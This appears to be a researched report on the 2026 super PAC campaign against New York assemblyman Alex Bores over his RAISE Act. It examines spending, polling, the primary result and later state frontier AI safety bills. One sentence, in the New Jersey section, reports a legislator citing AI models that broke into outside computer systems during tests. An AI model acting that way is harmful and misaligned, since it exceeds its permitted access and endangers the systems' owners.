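# Did Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores deter state AI safety legislators?

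## The super PAC, the RAISE Act and what deterrence would look like

Leading the Future is a network of American political committees that campaigns for light, national rules on artificial intelligence. Its main committee is a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Investors and executives from the AI industry launched it in August 2025. Three months later it chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill on the safety of the most powerful AI systems, and had just entered a race for Congress. The network spent millions against him, and he narrowly lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026.

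Few of the people who cared about that result thought it mattered only for one seat. The researcher Molly White, quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, pointed out that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. She thought the spending was about "sending a message to other candidates". If she is right, the campaign's effect depends on how state lawmakers with their own AI safety bills responded. They may have dropped the subject to avoid similar opposition, which would be deterrence, or they may have seen Bores become nationally known for his bill and wanted the same for themselves, which would be backfire.

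Leading the Future registered with the Federal Election Commission on 15 August 2025, according to a complaint that the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center (2026) later filed against two of its affiliates. By the spring of 2026 it had bought no election ads in its own name, but it had given $10 million each to two other super PACs, American Mission for Republican races and Think Big for Democratic ones. Think Big ran ads against Bores. The complaint alleges that both groups hide their real vendors by making nearly all their payments to two companies with Nevada addresses, formed on the same day. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, which Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes as the network's vehicle for issue advertising.

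Published totals for Leading the Future's funding differ. Campaign Legal Center lists $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, $25 million from each of its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and $100,000 from the AI search company Perplexity. That makes about $125 million, but the list probably includes the venture capitalists' money twice, once under the firm's name and once under the founders'. Counting it once gives just over $75 million, which matches Michigan Public's figure. The group's own total of more than $140 million, reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), also includes its affiliates.

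Two strategists run the network, one from each party. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a Republican digital consultancy. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York. Vlasto has also been a spokesman for the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake since 2023 (Moore, 2025, *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*).

Their public case is that AI rules should be national rather than set state by state. At the launch, Moffatt and Vlasto said they were up against "a vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation", according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). A spokesman, Jesse Hunt, later told NOTUS, for *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, that the group would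 back leaders who favour "a clear, consistent national framework" and would help the country win the race against China. The argument has some merit, because a company trains a frontier model (one of the most capable and costly general-purpose AI models) once and then sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state can end up setting the terms for the rest. Moffatt and Vlasto made roughly this complaint about Bores in a statement quoted in Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*, saying his legislation would "handcuff not only New York's, but the entire country's ability to lead".

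The national framework does not exist, which weakens the argument. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI both supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected. The ban was a form of preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, and it would have put very little in their place. Vlasto denies that the group opposes state laws as such. He told CNBC in July 2026 that it supports the RAISE Act, by which he meant the version the governor signed (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026).

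### The RAISE Act as the legislature passed it

Bores represents part of Manhattan, from the Upper East Side through Midtown. He worked in the tech industry for nearly a decade, including time at the data company Palantir, before winning his Assembly seat in 2022. In October 2025 he joined the race to succeed the retiring congressman Jerry Nadler.

In June 2025, the New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Bores sponsored with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after winning changes that weakened it. CNBC attributes the campaign against Bores in large part to his push for a tougher law than the one New York ended up with.

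The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applies to very few companies. It covers "large developers", which have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for training such models. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computational operations and cost over $100 million in computing. A smaller model also counts if a developer spends more than $5 million making it by distillation (training it on a large model's output). Universities doing academic research are exempt.

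The RAISE Act defines "critical harm" as at least a hundred people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm must result from a model either helping someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or doing something, with no meaningful human involvement, that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with appropriate redactions, and send it to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. It had to keep records of its safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a model acting on its own in a way that pointed to a greater risk of critical harm. Most of these requirements concerned disclosure, but one clause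 forbade a company to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The bill that passed required the developer to review its own protocol once a year. It did not require audits, though people often say it did, and LegiPlex, a bill-tracking service, listed annual independent audits in a summary from shortly before passage. Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, seeking up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for each later one. Private citizens could not sue under it.

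Thirty million dollars is not much to a company that spends several times that on a single training run. The industry had more reason to worry about the deployment clause and about other legislatures copying the bill. Beating Bores in a congressional primary could not undo the New York vote, but it could still affect the next bill, in another state or in Washington.

### The crypto precedent

Leading the Future largely inherited its strategy of spending heavily against one politician to influence others from Fairshake, which registered in 2023. Fairshake's largest backers included the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple Labs, along with Andreessen Horowitz, according to FactCheck.org's profile *Fairshake*. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $133 million in the 2024 elections, according to Protos' *How much Fairshake and its affiliates spent in your state*.

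Fairshake became known for its spending in two Senate races. In California it spent just over $10 million against Katie Porter, a congresswoman and crypto critic, who came third in the primary. In Ohio it opposed Senator Sherrod Brown, who chaired the banking committee and wanted stricter rules for crypto. Sludge's *The Crypto Industry Could Decide the Fate of the Senate* (2024) found in the filings that a Fairshake affiliate put $40.1 million into advertising for his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno, most of it within a month. Moreno won. The Ohio spending so angered the investor Ron Conway, a Fairshake donor, that he broke with the group. A year later, Moore observes, he was helping to fund Leading the Future alongside the same people.

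Fairshake's ads "almost never mention crypto", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Crypto's political money cannon still has millions to deploy* (2024), so voters would hardly have known that crypto was the issue. The ads against Porter attacked her integrity, because crypto does not decide many votes. They were meant as a lesson for other politicians, who knew why Fairshake had spent the money.

Deterrence works through a fairly simple calculation. A legislator thinking of sponsoring a bill can weigh what it might achieve, and the credit it might bring, against the chance that a super PAC attacks multiplied by the damage an attack would do. For most bills that chance is close to zero. One conspicuous defeat makes it seem higher to everyone watching, while the attacker has paid for only one race. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author was urging readers to donate to Bores and so is not neutral,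 compares this to the reputation of the pro-Israel group AIPAC, where the mere possibility of an attack keeps politicians in line. It also reports that an unnamed political operative called the choice of Porter "a masterpiece", because everyone else learned from it that even slight criticism of crypto could end a career.

Senator Tim Scott of South Carolina, who took over the banking committee, said that the crypto industry "literally" put Moreno in the Senate, according to Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*. That probably overstates the industry's role, since Donald Trump carried Ohio by about eleven points on the same day, and Porter might well have lost anyway. But the spending could still deter other politicians if they thought it had decided the race, and some seem to have thought so. Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026) reports that Brown, who is running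 again in 2026, has softened on crypto, and Chris Pappas, a New Hampshire Democrat running for the Senate, went from an F to an A in a crypto advocacy group's ratings within eight months. Some of that may be ordinary adjustment to an industry that was winning in Washington anyway.

The method may also work less well for AI. A politician could drop the subject of crypto and lose almost no votes, but the public worries about AI. NOTUS cites a Gallup poll in which 80 per cent of Americans favoured AI safety even if it slowed development. Fairshake was also trying to sway only the 535 members of Congress, whereas there are more than seven thousand state legislators, the great majority of whom will never run in a race on which any group spends $10 million.

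### What the group said, and what Bores says it said

Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would oppose Bores, citing his work on the state bill. According to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, it also promised to "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates in states across the country" whom it accused of playing politics with American leadership in AI, a public threat that reached well beyond one district. Its launch statement, published in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), had already named New York, California, Illinois and Ohio as the first states where the network would operate.

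A week before the primary, Bores (2026) wrote in *Alex Bores*, an article for The Nation, that the founders had "said publicly" that they wanted to "make an example" of him. His campaign used the same sentence in a text reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Consider supporting Alex Bores*. Neither text gives a date or place for the founders' statement. The New York Times had used the expression on 1 May 2026, in a passage that Campaign Legal Center quotes, but as its reporters' own description of what the super PAC was doing. The phrase does not appear in the launch statement or in what the press quoted from the November announcement. The attribution to the founders therefore comes from Bores. The phrase may be a fair summary of their strategy, but it is not evidence that they admitted to it.

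Leading the Future's opponents believed the strategy could work. Brad Carson, a former congressman who founded Public First, the rival network that favours stronger AI safeguards, told NOTUS that he wanted candidates to know they need not fear "the Death Star" coming after them for raising AI policy. Carson had a reason to stress the threat, because he was using that fear to raise money.

### What each hypothesis predicts

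Bores wrote that if he lost, "a chilling effect" would spread to every statehouse and congressional office, and that if he won, others would learn that a candidate could withstand the super PAC's spending. But the election result alone is too simple a test of deterrence, since a narrow loss might frighten nobody and an expensive win might still put people off. A better test is how other politicians behaved, especially on frontier safety bills, which make the developers of frontier models plan for, disclose or report catastrophic risks.

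| Where to look | Deterrence predicts | Backfire predicts |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier safety bills | Fewer than there would otherwise have been | More, and in more states |
| Bills already under way | Sponsors withdraw or weaken them | Sponsors hold firm or ask for more |
| What lawmakers say | Some admit to fear, perhaps only in private | Some treat the industry's hostility as a credential |
| Candidates for office | They avoid AI | They campaign on it |
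| Lawmakers seeking higher office | They retreat furthest | They take up the issue most eagerly |

The last row is the most informative. Leading the Future named Bores as a target about a month after he entered a federal race, and most of its known spending has gone into federal races. An assemblymember with a safe seat and no plans to leave it therefore has little to fear from the group. Members who hope to be in Congress in four years have much more reason to worry, so if the campaign frightened anyone, it should have frightened them first.

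The two effects can also occur together. The attacks might have made voters in Manhattan warm to Bores while deterring a state senator in the Midwest who had no rich allies to pay for a defence.

Of the two, deterrence is much harder to see. Most state legislatures convene in January, so the November threat arrived just as members were deciding what to introduce. A lawmaker who read about Bores and quietly dropped a draft bill would leave no record for a bill tracker to count. That lawmaker would also be unlikely to admit it later, because admitting fear looks weak to voters and shows other super PACs that threats work. The legislators who do talk to reporters about industry money are mostly the ones who decided to defy it, so press coverage will tend to make lawmakers look braver than they are.

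Counting AI bills could miss deterrence, because public concern about AI was growing and the total could rise even while fear held back some of the boldest bills. A fairer test would compare frontier safety bills with bills on subjects that Leading the Future does not fight over, such as protecting children online, where CNBC found that the two rival networks partly agree. If only the frontier bills stalled, that would suggest deterrence.

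If legislators did retreat, the super PAC would not be the only possible cause. In December 2025, within weeks of the threat to Bores, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states that pass them. A legislator who shelved a bill in January may have been worried about the state's broadband money. Public First had also pledged $50 million to support candidates who favour regulation, so a sponsor who felt bolder in 2026 may have been counting on that money rather than reacting to the attack on Bores. The best evidence would come from tracking what individual sponsors were proposing before November 2025 and what became of those proposals afterwards. It would also help to compare whether sponsors hoping to run for Congress gave more ground than colleagues who planned to stay in the state legislature.

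## The race in New York's 12th district

New York's 12th congressional district covers the middle of Manhattan, including the Upper West Side, the Upper East Side and Midtown. It is wealthy and overwhelmingly Democratic, so the Democratic primary in effect decides the seat, and the winner can expect to hold it for as long as they like. Nadler announced in September 2025 that he would retire, and a large field formed quickly. By spring four candidates stood out: Bores; Micah Lasher, a first-term assemblyman from the Upper West Side who had once worked for Nadler; Jack Schlossberg, a social media personality and grandson of John F. Kennedy; and George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican who built his whole campaign on a promise to impeach President Trump.

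Their policies barely differed. When an interviewer asked Bores to name a disagreement with Lasher, he could not think of one.

### From the announcement to the vote

Bores says he learned by phone on 16 November 2025 that an AI super PAC would target him. Leading the Future went public the next morning. In a statement carried by Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025), Moffatt and Vlasto accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation". The group first promised to spend "millions". Three weeks later, according to Bores, it raised the figure to at least $10 million. It ended up spending less than that.

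Bores welcomed the attention. Common Dreams reported his reply that if the industry was scared of regulators who understood its business, "they are telling on themselves". The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an ally that campaigns against the big technology companies, said in a press release on the day of the announcement that the attacks would bolster his reputation on AI safety.

Think Big's first ad ran in December and cost nearly $120,000. It criticised Bores's support for AI regulation, according to NOTUS. The second ran in late January, cost $326,000 and was about Palantir, where Bores had worked until 2019. It claimed that he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency.

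City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* reports that Palantir had a contract with ICE while Bores worked there. He says he never worked on it, refused to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract he did work on, and left the company because of ICE. But the controversy over the ICE contract had begun well before he left. His campaign sent cease-and-desist letters to Think Big and to the television stations, calling the ad "false and defamatory". Think Big did not back down. Vlasto accused Bores of hypocrisy and demanded that he disclose all his work at Palantir, which suggests that the group had no proof he had worked on the ICE contract. The hypocrisy charge was awkward for Vlasto because Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder and Trump supporter, was a donor to the network. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale's money had gone to the Republican affiliate, American Mission.

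Before the ads appeared, Bores told Politico Magazine, for *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), that he expected them to have little to do with policy. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* cites a June 2025 poll in which 84 per cent of New Yorkers supported his AI law, the RAISE Act, so an ad telling Manhattan Democrats that he had regulated AI companies would probably have helped him. ICE was a more damaging subject because federal agents had just killed two people in Minneapolis, Lasher had travelled there to join the protests, and every candidate was trying to look like Trump's toughest opponent.

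Fairshake used the same method, and it broadens the threat to other legislators, because a popular bill doesn't protect its sponsor from ads about something else. But few legislators have anything in their past that would hurt them as much as having worked at Palantir could hurt a Democrat in Manhattan.

Bores began to receive help in late winter, most of it from Carson's network, Public First. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), the network centres on a nonprofit, Public First Action, which has ties to three super PACs. By 24 February, the nonprofit had given $2.65 million to the one for Democratic races, Jobs and Democracy PAC, though that PAC was also spending in North Carolina. Two smaller super PACs, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, also bought ads for Bores. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and an investor in Anthropic, pledged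 about $3.5 million.

A last group, Guardrails Alliance, bought its first ads five days before the vote. Wimbish (2026), in *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*, reports that it had already raised $5 million and lists two teachers' and professors' unions and the Working Families Party among its funders. The Center for Political Accountability (2026) found that the group reported only $741,778 in receipts up to 30 June, so if Wimbish's figure is right, most of the $5 million must have been pledges or money held elsewhere.

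Bores's rivals used this help against him. Schlossberg told him, "You're in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic" (Associated Press, quoted in Newsday, 2026).

Lasher won on 23 June with 41,940 votes (38.9 per cent), ahead of Bores with 37,637 (34.9 per cent). Schlossberg came third with 10.9 per cent, and the remaining candidates shared about 15 per cent. According to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, Bores said in his concession speech that powerful people had "decided they wanted to make me an example".

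### Who paid

Federal filings show that Think Big spent $8.16 million against Bores. The lower figures in some reports, such as the Associated Press's $7.6 million, date from before the vote. Totals for spending in support of Bores vary more because reporters counted different groups. NOTUS's figure of about $13 million covers only the Public First network. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives $19 million for all the super PACs that want stronger AI safeguards. Larsen's pledge and the smaller groups account for most or all of the difference. Leading the Future puts the pro-Bores total at $21 million, spread over five super PACs.

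| Spender | Position | Amount | For each $1 spent against Bores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Against Bores | $8.16 million | |
| Public First network, as counted by NOTUS | For Bores | about $13 million | $1.60 |
| All pro-safety groups, as counted by Rogelberg | For Bores | about $19 million | $2.30 |
| All pro-Bores groups, as counted by Leading the Future in The New Republic | For Bores | $21 million | $2.60 |
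| Super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | about $10 million | |

By any of these counts, the groups supporting Bores outspent the group attacking him, probably by about two to one. Not all of the money supporting him is strictly AI money, since Larsen made his fortune in crypto and unions paid for part of the Guardrails campaign.

In early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* listed $4.17 million spent against Bores and $5.50 million spent for him. If Rogelberg's total is right, about 70 per cent of the money supporting Bores was spent in the last three weeks.

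It is not publicly known who gave Public First most of the $13 million, because Public First Action does not disclose its donors. Anthropic's $20 million is the only large gift that is public, and Anthropic announced it itself. A spokesman told CNBC that this gift could pay only for educating the public about AI policy and not for political purposes. Carson said in the Associated Press report that he had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything, and he told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google and other AI companies had contributed.

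The restriction on Anthropic's gift also matters less than it may seem to, because a nonprofit that receives money for educational work can spend more of its other money on elections. Still, Vlasto's claim that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds spent millions to send Bores to Congress goes beyond the evidence, at least for the company's own money. Support from individuals connected with Anthropic is easier to show. Its employees gave $186,000 directly to his campaign, more than the staff of any other AI company in Transformer's tracker.

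OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, paid for much of the campaign, but there is no evidence that the company itself did. In OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published three weeks before the primary, the company said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, did not direct Leading the Future and had no outside group speaking for it. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had already said of the network that runs Think Big, "That's not OpenAI." The Tech Oversight Project called this a lie, pointing out that Brockman and his wife had given about a third of the super PAC's money. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) adds that Lehane, according to the Wall Street Journal, took part in the early conversations that led to the group. Some OpenAI employees supported Bores, and Transformer's tracker lists 21 contributions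 from them, worth $57,500.

A Leading the Future spokesperson told The New Republic that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war. That is wrong about this race, because Leading the Future had pledged $10 million and run two ads before Jobs and Democracy PAC received most of its money. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, makes a better version of the argument. He told Rogelberg that Leading the Future would probably never have existed if Anthropic had not supported state AI laws. That may be true, but Anthropic's support for those laws was not election spending.

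### Did the attack raise his profile?

Nathan Calvin is general counsel of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. He told Axios, for Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash then took him to within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. Nobody seems to have published a poll from before the announcement, so the first half of the claim is hard to check. These are the public polls that followed, in per cent:

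| Dates (2026) | Pollster | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–9 February | Schoen Cooperman | 9 | 8 | 23 |
| 22–25 February | Schoen Cooperman | 11 | 6 | 23 |
| 26–27 February | Public Policy Polling | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| 25 February–2 March | GQR | 11 | 11 | 25 |
| 9–13 March | Hart Research | 19 | 14 | 22 |
| 16–22 April | Honan Strategy | 19 | 28 | 20 |
| 6–9 May | Hart Research | 21 | 20 | 17 |
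| 12–14 May | GQR | 26 | 23 | 14 |
| 11–15 May | Tavern Research | 20 | 16 | 17 |
| 16–17 May | Emerson College | 20 | 22 | 11 |
| 23 June | Result | 35 | 39 | 11 |

Calvin is probably right that Bores started in single digits, since a poll in early February still put him at 9 per cent. But that poll weakens the rest of Calvin's argument. It came eleven weeks after the announcement, when Bores had already had national press coverage, a public threat of $10 million and two attack ads. If anger at the super PAC alone was going to win over Manhattan voters, some of the effect should have been visible by then.

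His support rose later, though it is hard to say exactly when. Two firms polling in the same week around the end of February put him at 20 and 11 per cent. Most of these polls came from Democratic firms, which often work for candidates or their allies, and the samples were small.

Lasher's rise is a bigger problem for the backfire theory. He went from 8 per cent in the first poll to 39 per cent at the election, a larger gain than Bores's, without an AI super PAC making him famous. Both men were state legislators whom most voters had never heard of in February. Schlossberg, who started with a famous name, lost support as voters learned about the others. Some of what Calvin calls backlash is the support that serious candidates normally gain as an election approaches.

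Fundraising provides slightly better evidence that the campaign backfired. By 3 June Bores had raised $3.65 million, a million more than Lasher, though less than Schlossberg or Conway. As of February, only 12 per cent of his money had come from inside the district and most had come from outside New York City, so he had a national following. It is less certain how much of that support resulted from the attack. He had entered the race in October, so his first quarterly report covers weeks both before and after the announcement. He had also sponsored the RAISE Act, which gave people who care about AI safety a reason to donate even without the attack.

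The clearest change was in press coverage. Before November 2025, Bores was known mainly in New York politics and among people who follow AI policy, though Time had put him on its list of influential people in AI that August. Afterwards, he was the subject of long articles in national magazines and a guest on Ezra Klein's podcast. Most of these outlets were interested in a state assemblyman because of the super PAC. The Associated Press, in a report in Newsday, described him as having become a "nationally recognized cautionary tale". A legislator in another state could read this kind of fame as encouragement or as a warning.

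The attack also prompted some of the spending in Bores's defence. Larsen said that his decision to get involved "resulted directly" from threats to make examples of candidates who favour regulation. The Guardrails ads were entirely about the attack, with the message that "AI oligarchs" were trying to buy the seat. The effects of the attack and the defence therefore cannot be fully separated, but they are still distinct, because without rich allies Bores would have had the headlines and the Palantir ads and little means of answering them.

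Kelsey Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, published the day before the vote, that the failure went deeper because Leading the Future had bet against AI becoming important to voters and was losing that bet. She is right that AI was becoming more important to voters. In a Blue Rose Research survey cited by Rogelberg, it had gained more importance than any other issue, but it still ranked only 29th out of 39. The attack certainly made Bores better known and better funded, but the evidence that it made Manhattan voters like him more is weak.

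### Did the attack beat him?

Bores lost by 4,303 votes out of 107,890. He would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters, 2 per cent of everyone who voted, had chosen him instead. With a margin that small, $8 million of advertising about ICE could have changed the result, but so could several other factors.

Several other factors look at least as important as Think Big's spending. Nadler's endorsement of Lasher mattered in a district Nadler had represented for years, and the two shared a base on the Upper West Side. Governor Hochul also endorsed Lasher. Bloomberg's $10 million, all of it in support of Lasher, was more than Think Big spent. Liam Elkind and Erik Bottcher dropped out and then backed Lasher. The other candidates who stayed in the race took about 26 per cent of the vote between them, more than six times the winning margin, and voters in a congressional primary in New York cannot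 rank a second choice.

Lasher also did unexpectedly well on the Upper East Side, which Bores represents in the Assembly. If the Palantir ads hurt Bores, they may well have done so there, but Bloomberg's spending also reached those neighbourhoods.

Bores averaged about 22 per cent in the May polls and Lasher about 20, figures that do not really support Rogelberg's claim that Lasher was expected to win anyway. The final weeks seem to have gone slightly better for Lasher, who gained 17 points between the Emerson poll and the result, while Bores gained 15, even though the groups supporting Bores spent most of their money in that period.

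Leading the Future's attack seems more likely to have helped Bores get as close as he did than to have caused his defeat, and he seems to have lost to a candidate with stronger local support. The attack would have caused his defeat only if it hurt him more than the coverage and defensive spending it provoked helped him. That is possible, because voters may remember claims about ICE better than praise for an AI law, and the money from people connected with Anthropic gave his rivals a good argument against him.

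Leading the Future did not claim the result as a victory when Axios asked. Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework. Calvin took this as a sign that the group knew it was not responsible for the result. A simpler explanation is that the winner, Lasher, was hardly an ally. Axios notes that he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. On election night he said of the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and Rogelberg reports that he promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Carson had said before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way".

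As far as votes in Congress go, Leading the Future spent $8 million to replace one supporter of the RAISE Act with another. The spending makes more sense as a message to other politicians, but that message is less clear because Lasher had co-sponsored the same bill and Think Big did not attack him. A cautious state legislator could reasonably conclude that being the main sponsor of a frontier safety bill is risky, but that co-sponsoring one and voting for it is still fairly safe.

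## State AI safety bills after the threat

State legislatures passed 109 AI laws in the first half of 2026, down from 121 in the same months of 2025 (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). The count comes from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which Brennen directs. The number of states that passed any AI law fell from 39 to 29, but those states averaged about 3.8 laws each, up from 3.1. Ten of the 21 states without a new law were still in session on 1 July.

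Legislators were still interested in AI. They introduced more AI bills than in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit cited in Levy (2026), *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*. If sponsors had been frightened, they would have filed fewer. Since more bills were introduced but fewer became law, the trouble seems to have come later, when bills reached legislative leaders and governors.

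These totals cover everything from chatbots to health insurance, though, and Leading the Future attacked Bores over a much narrower kind of bill.

### Frontier safety bills

Early in 2026, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* listed six states with bills on catastrophic risks from frontier models: Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Some of these bills may predate the threat to Bores, because many states carry bills over from one year to the next. By July, only Illinois had passed one. Connecticut adopted just one element of such bills, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers. In October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still listed only California, New York and Illinois as having frontier AI laws.

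| State | Proposal | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315: safety frameworks, incident reports, yearly outside audits | Law since 6 July 2026 |
| Massachusetts | Independent risk reviews at least every 120 days | Passed by the Senate, in talks with the House |
| New York | S.10373: outside checks on compliance with the RAISE Act | In committee |
| New Jersey | A5275: disclosures to the attorney general | Committee hearing in October, no vote |
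| Michigan | HB 4668: close to the original RAISE Act, plus audits | Not law by October |
| Nebraska | LB 1083: safety and child protection plans | Not law by October |
| Tennessee | HB 1898: safety and child protection plans | Not law by October |
| Utah | HB 286: safety and child protection plans | Died in the Senate |

The Massachusetts proposal goes further than the others. An early bill there, S. 2630, copied California's text. Under the version the state Senate passed on 24 July, a month after Bores lost, outside evaluators would test models for catastrophic risks at least once every 120 days and publish their findings. The state could not use the findings to stop a model. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic supports the plan, while OpenAI would rather other states copied Illinois. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From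 Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google sides with OpenAI.

The Massachusetts proposal may still fail. The Senate put it into an economic development bill, and the House version has nothing on frontier AI. The two chambers have been negotiating since 30 July, and the bill dies if they do not agree by 5 January 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). But the proposal's sponsor, Senator Barry Finegold, is one of the negotiators, and the proposal hardly suggests a retreat, since it would require more than any state has enacted.

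In New Jersey, first-term assemblyman Andrew Macurdy introduced three AI bills in May 2026, at the height of the fight over Bores. One would require certain developers to report to the attorney general. At a hearing on 19 October, he spoke of "catastrophic threats" and pointed to recent cases in which AI models had broken into outside computer systems during tests (Seewald 2026, *Macurdy AI bills draw warnings about costs, rapidly advancing AI models*). California already had its frontier AI law, and the bills Levy describes there concerned chatbots and the use of AI to fire workers.

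The industry fights less hard over companion chatbots than over frontier AI, so chatbot bills offer a comparison. Brennen found that legislators introduced more than 100 of them in 2026 and passed 14. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan list eight frontier bills by number, and SB 315 makes nine, of which one became law. The success rates are about the same, so any deterrence must have kept bills from being filed. Nobody knows how many frontier bills legislators would otherwise have filed. The comparison is also flawed because Trump's executive order told federal officials to leave state child safety laws alone, which gave legislators a reason to prefer chatbot bills even if they had never heard of Bores.

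### New York: who weakened the RAISE Act

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, a month after Leading the Future named Bores as its target, on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the original text and replaced it with one based largely on SB 53, California's frontier law. The main differences appear in Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026):

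| | Passed in June 2025 | California's law | Final New York law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $1 million | $1 million, $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting most safety incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
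| Outside audits | No | No | No |

The bill was weakened after the threat, as deterrence would predict, but by Governor Hochul rather than its sponsors. Trade groups were already pressing her to reject it by 12 November, five days before the announcement about Bores (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure*, 2025). In December she crossed out the whole text and substituted California's almost word for word, according to people who had seen the document (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). Sources told Transformer that she had gone further than the local tech lobby, Tech:NYC, was asking (*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*).

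The sponsors fought back. In a post quoted by Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*, Gounardes wrote that New York could lead or could "cave to the pressure of the same Big Tech and VC bullies". City & State New York (2025) reported that the talks seemed deadlocked for a while. Hochul's draft had a 15-day reporting deadline, but the final law has a 72-hour one. It also allows higher fines for repeat violations than California does. So Bores and Gounardes won some stricter terms in the month after the super PAC singled Bores out.

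Gounardes later gave the closest thing to a first-hand account of industry pressure changing a frontier AI bill. He told San Francisco Public Press that during the negotiations "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC community", meaning venture capitalists, and he named Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future's largest backer. But he was describing online ads and text messages against the RAISE Act itself. He did not say that the attack on the congressional campaign of Bores, his co-sponsor, had made anyone give way.

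The missing audits are a separate matter. The bill that passed had no audit rule, so the audits were gone at least five months before Leading the Future named Bores. Cooley, a law firm, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) both wrongly treat them as lost after the bill passed, and *Show Your Work* blames "heavy industry influence".

Bores told Axios (*The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy*) that the audit section had become "weakened", and that lawmakers in other states feared a weak version would become the most anyone could ask for, so he and Gounardes decided to save audits for another bill. A sponsor has an obvious motive to describe a loss as a tactic, and lobbying may well be why the section was weak. But Gounardes did introduce another bill on 15 May 2026, according to Smith Moses (2026). Its text would require large developers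 to open their unredacted safety documents to an outside verifier.

### Illinois: stricter rules with industry support

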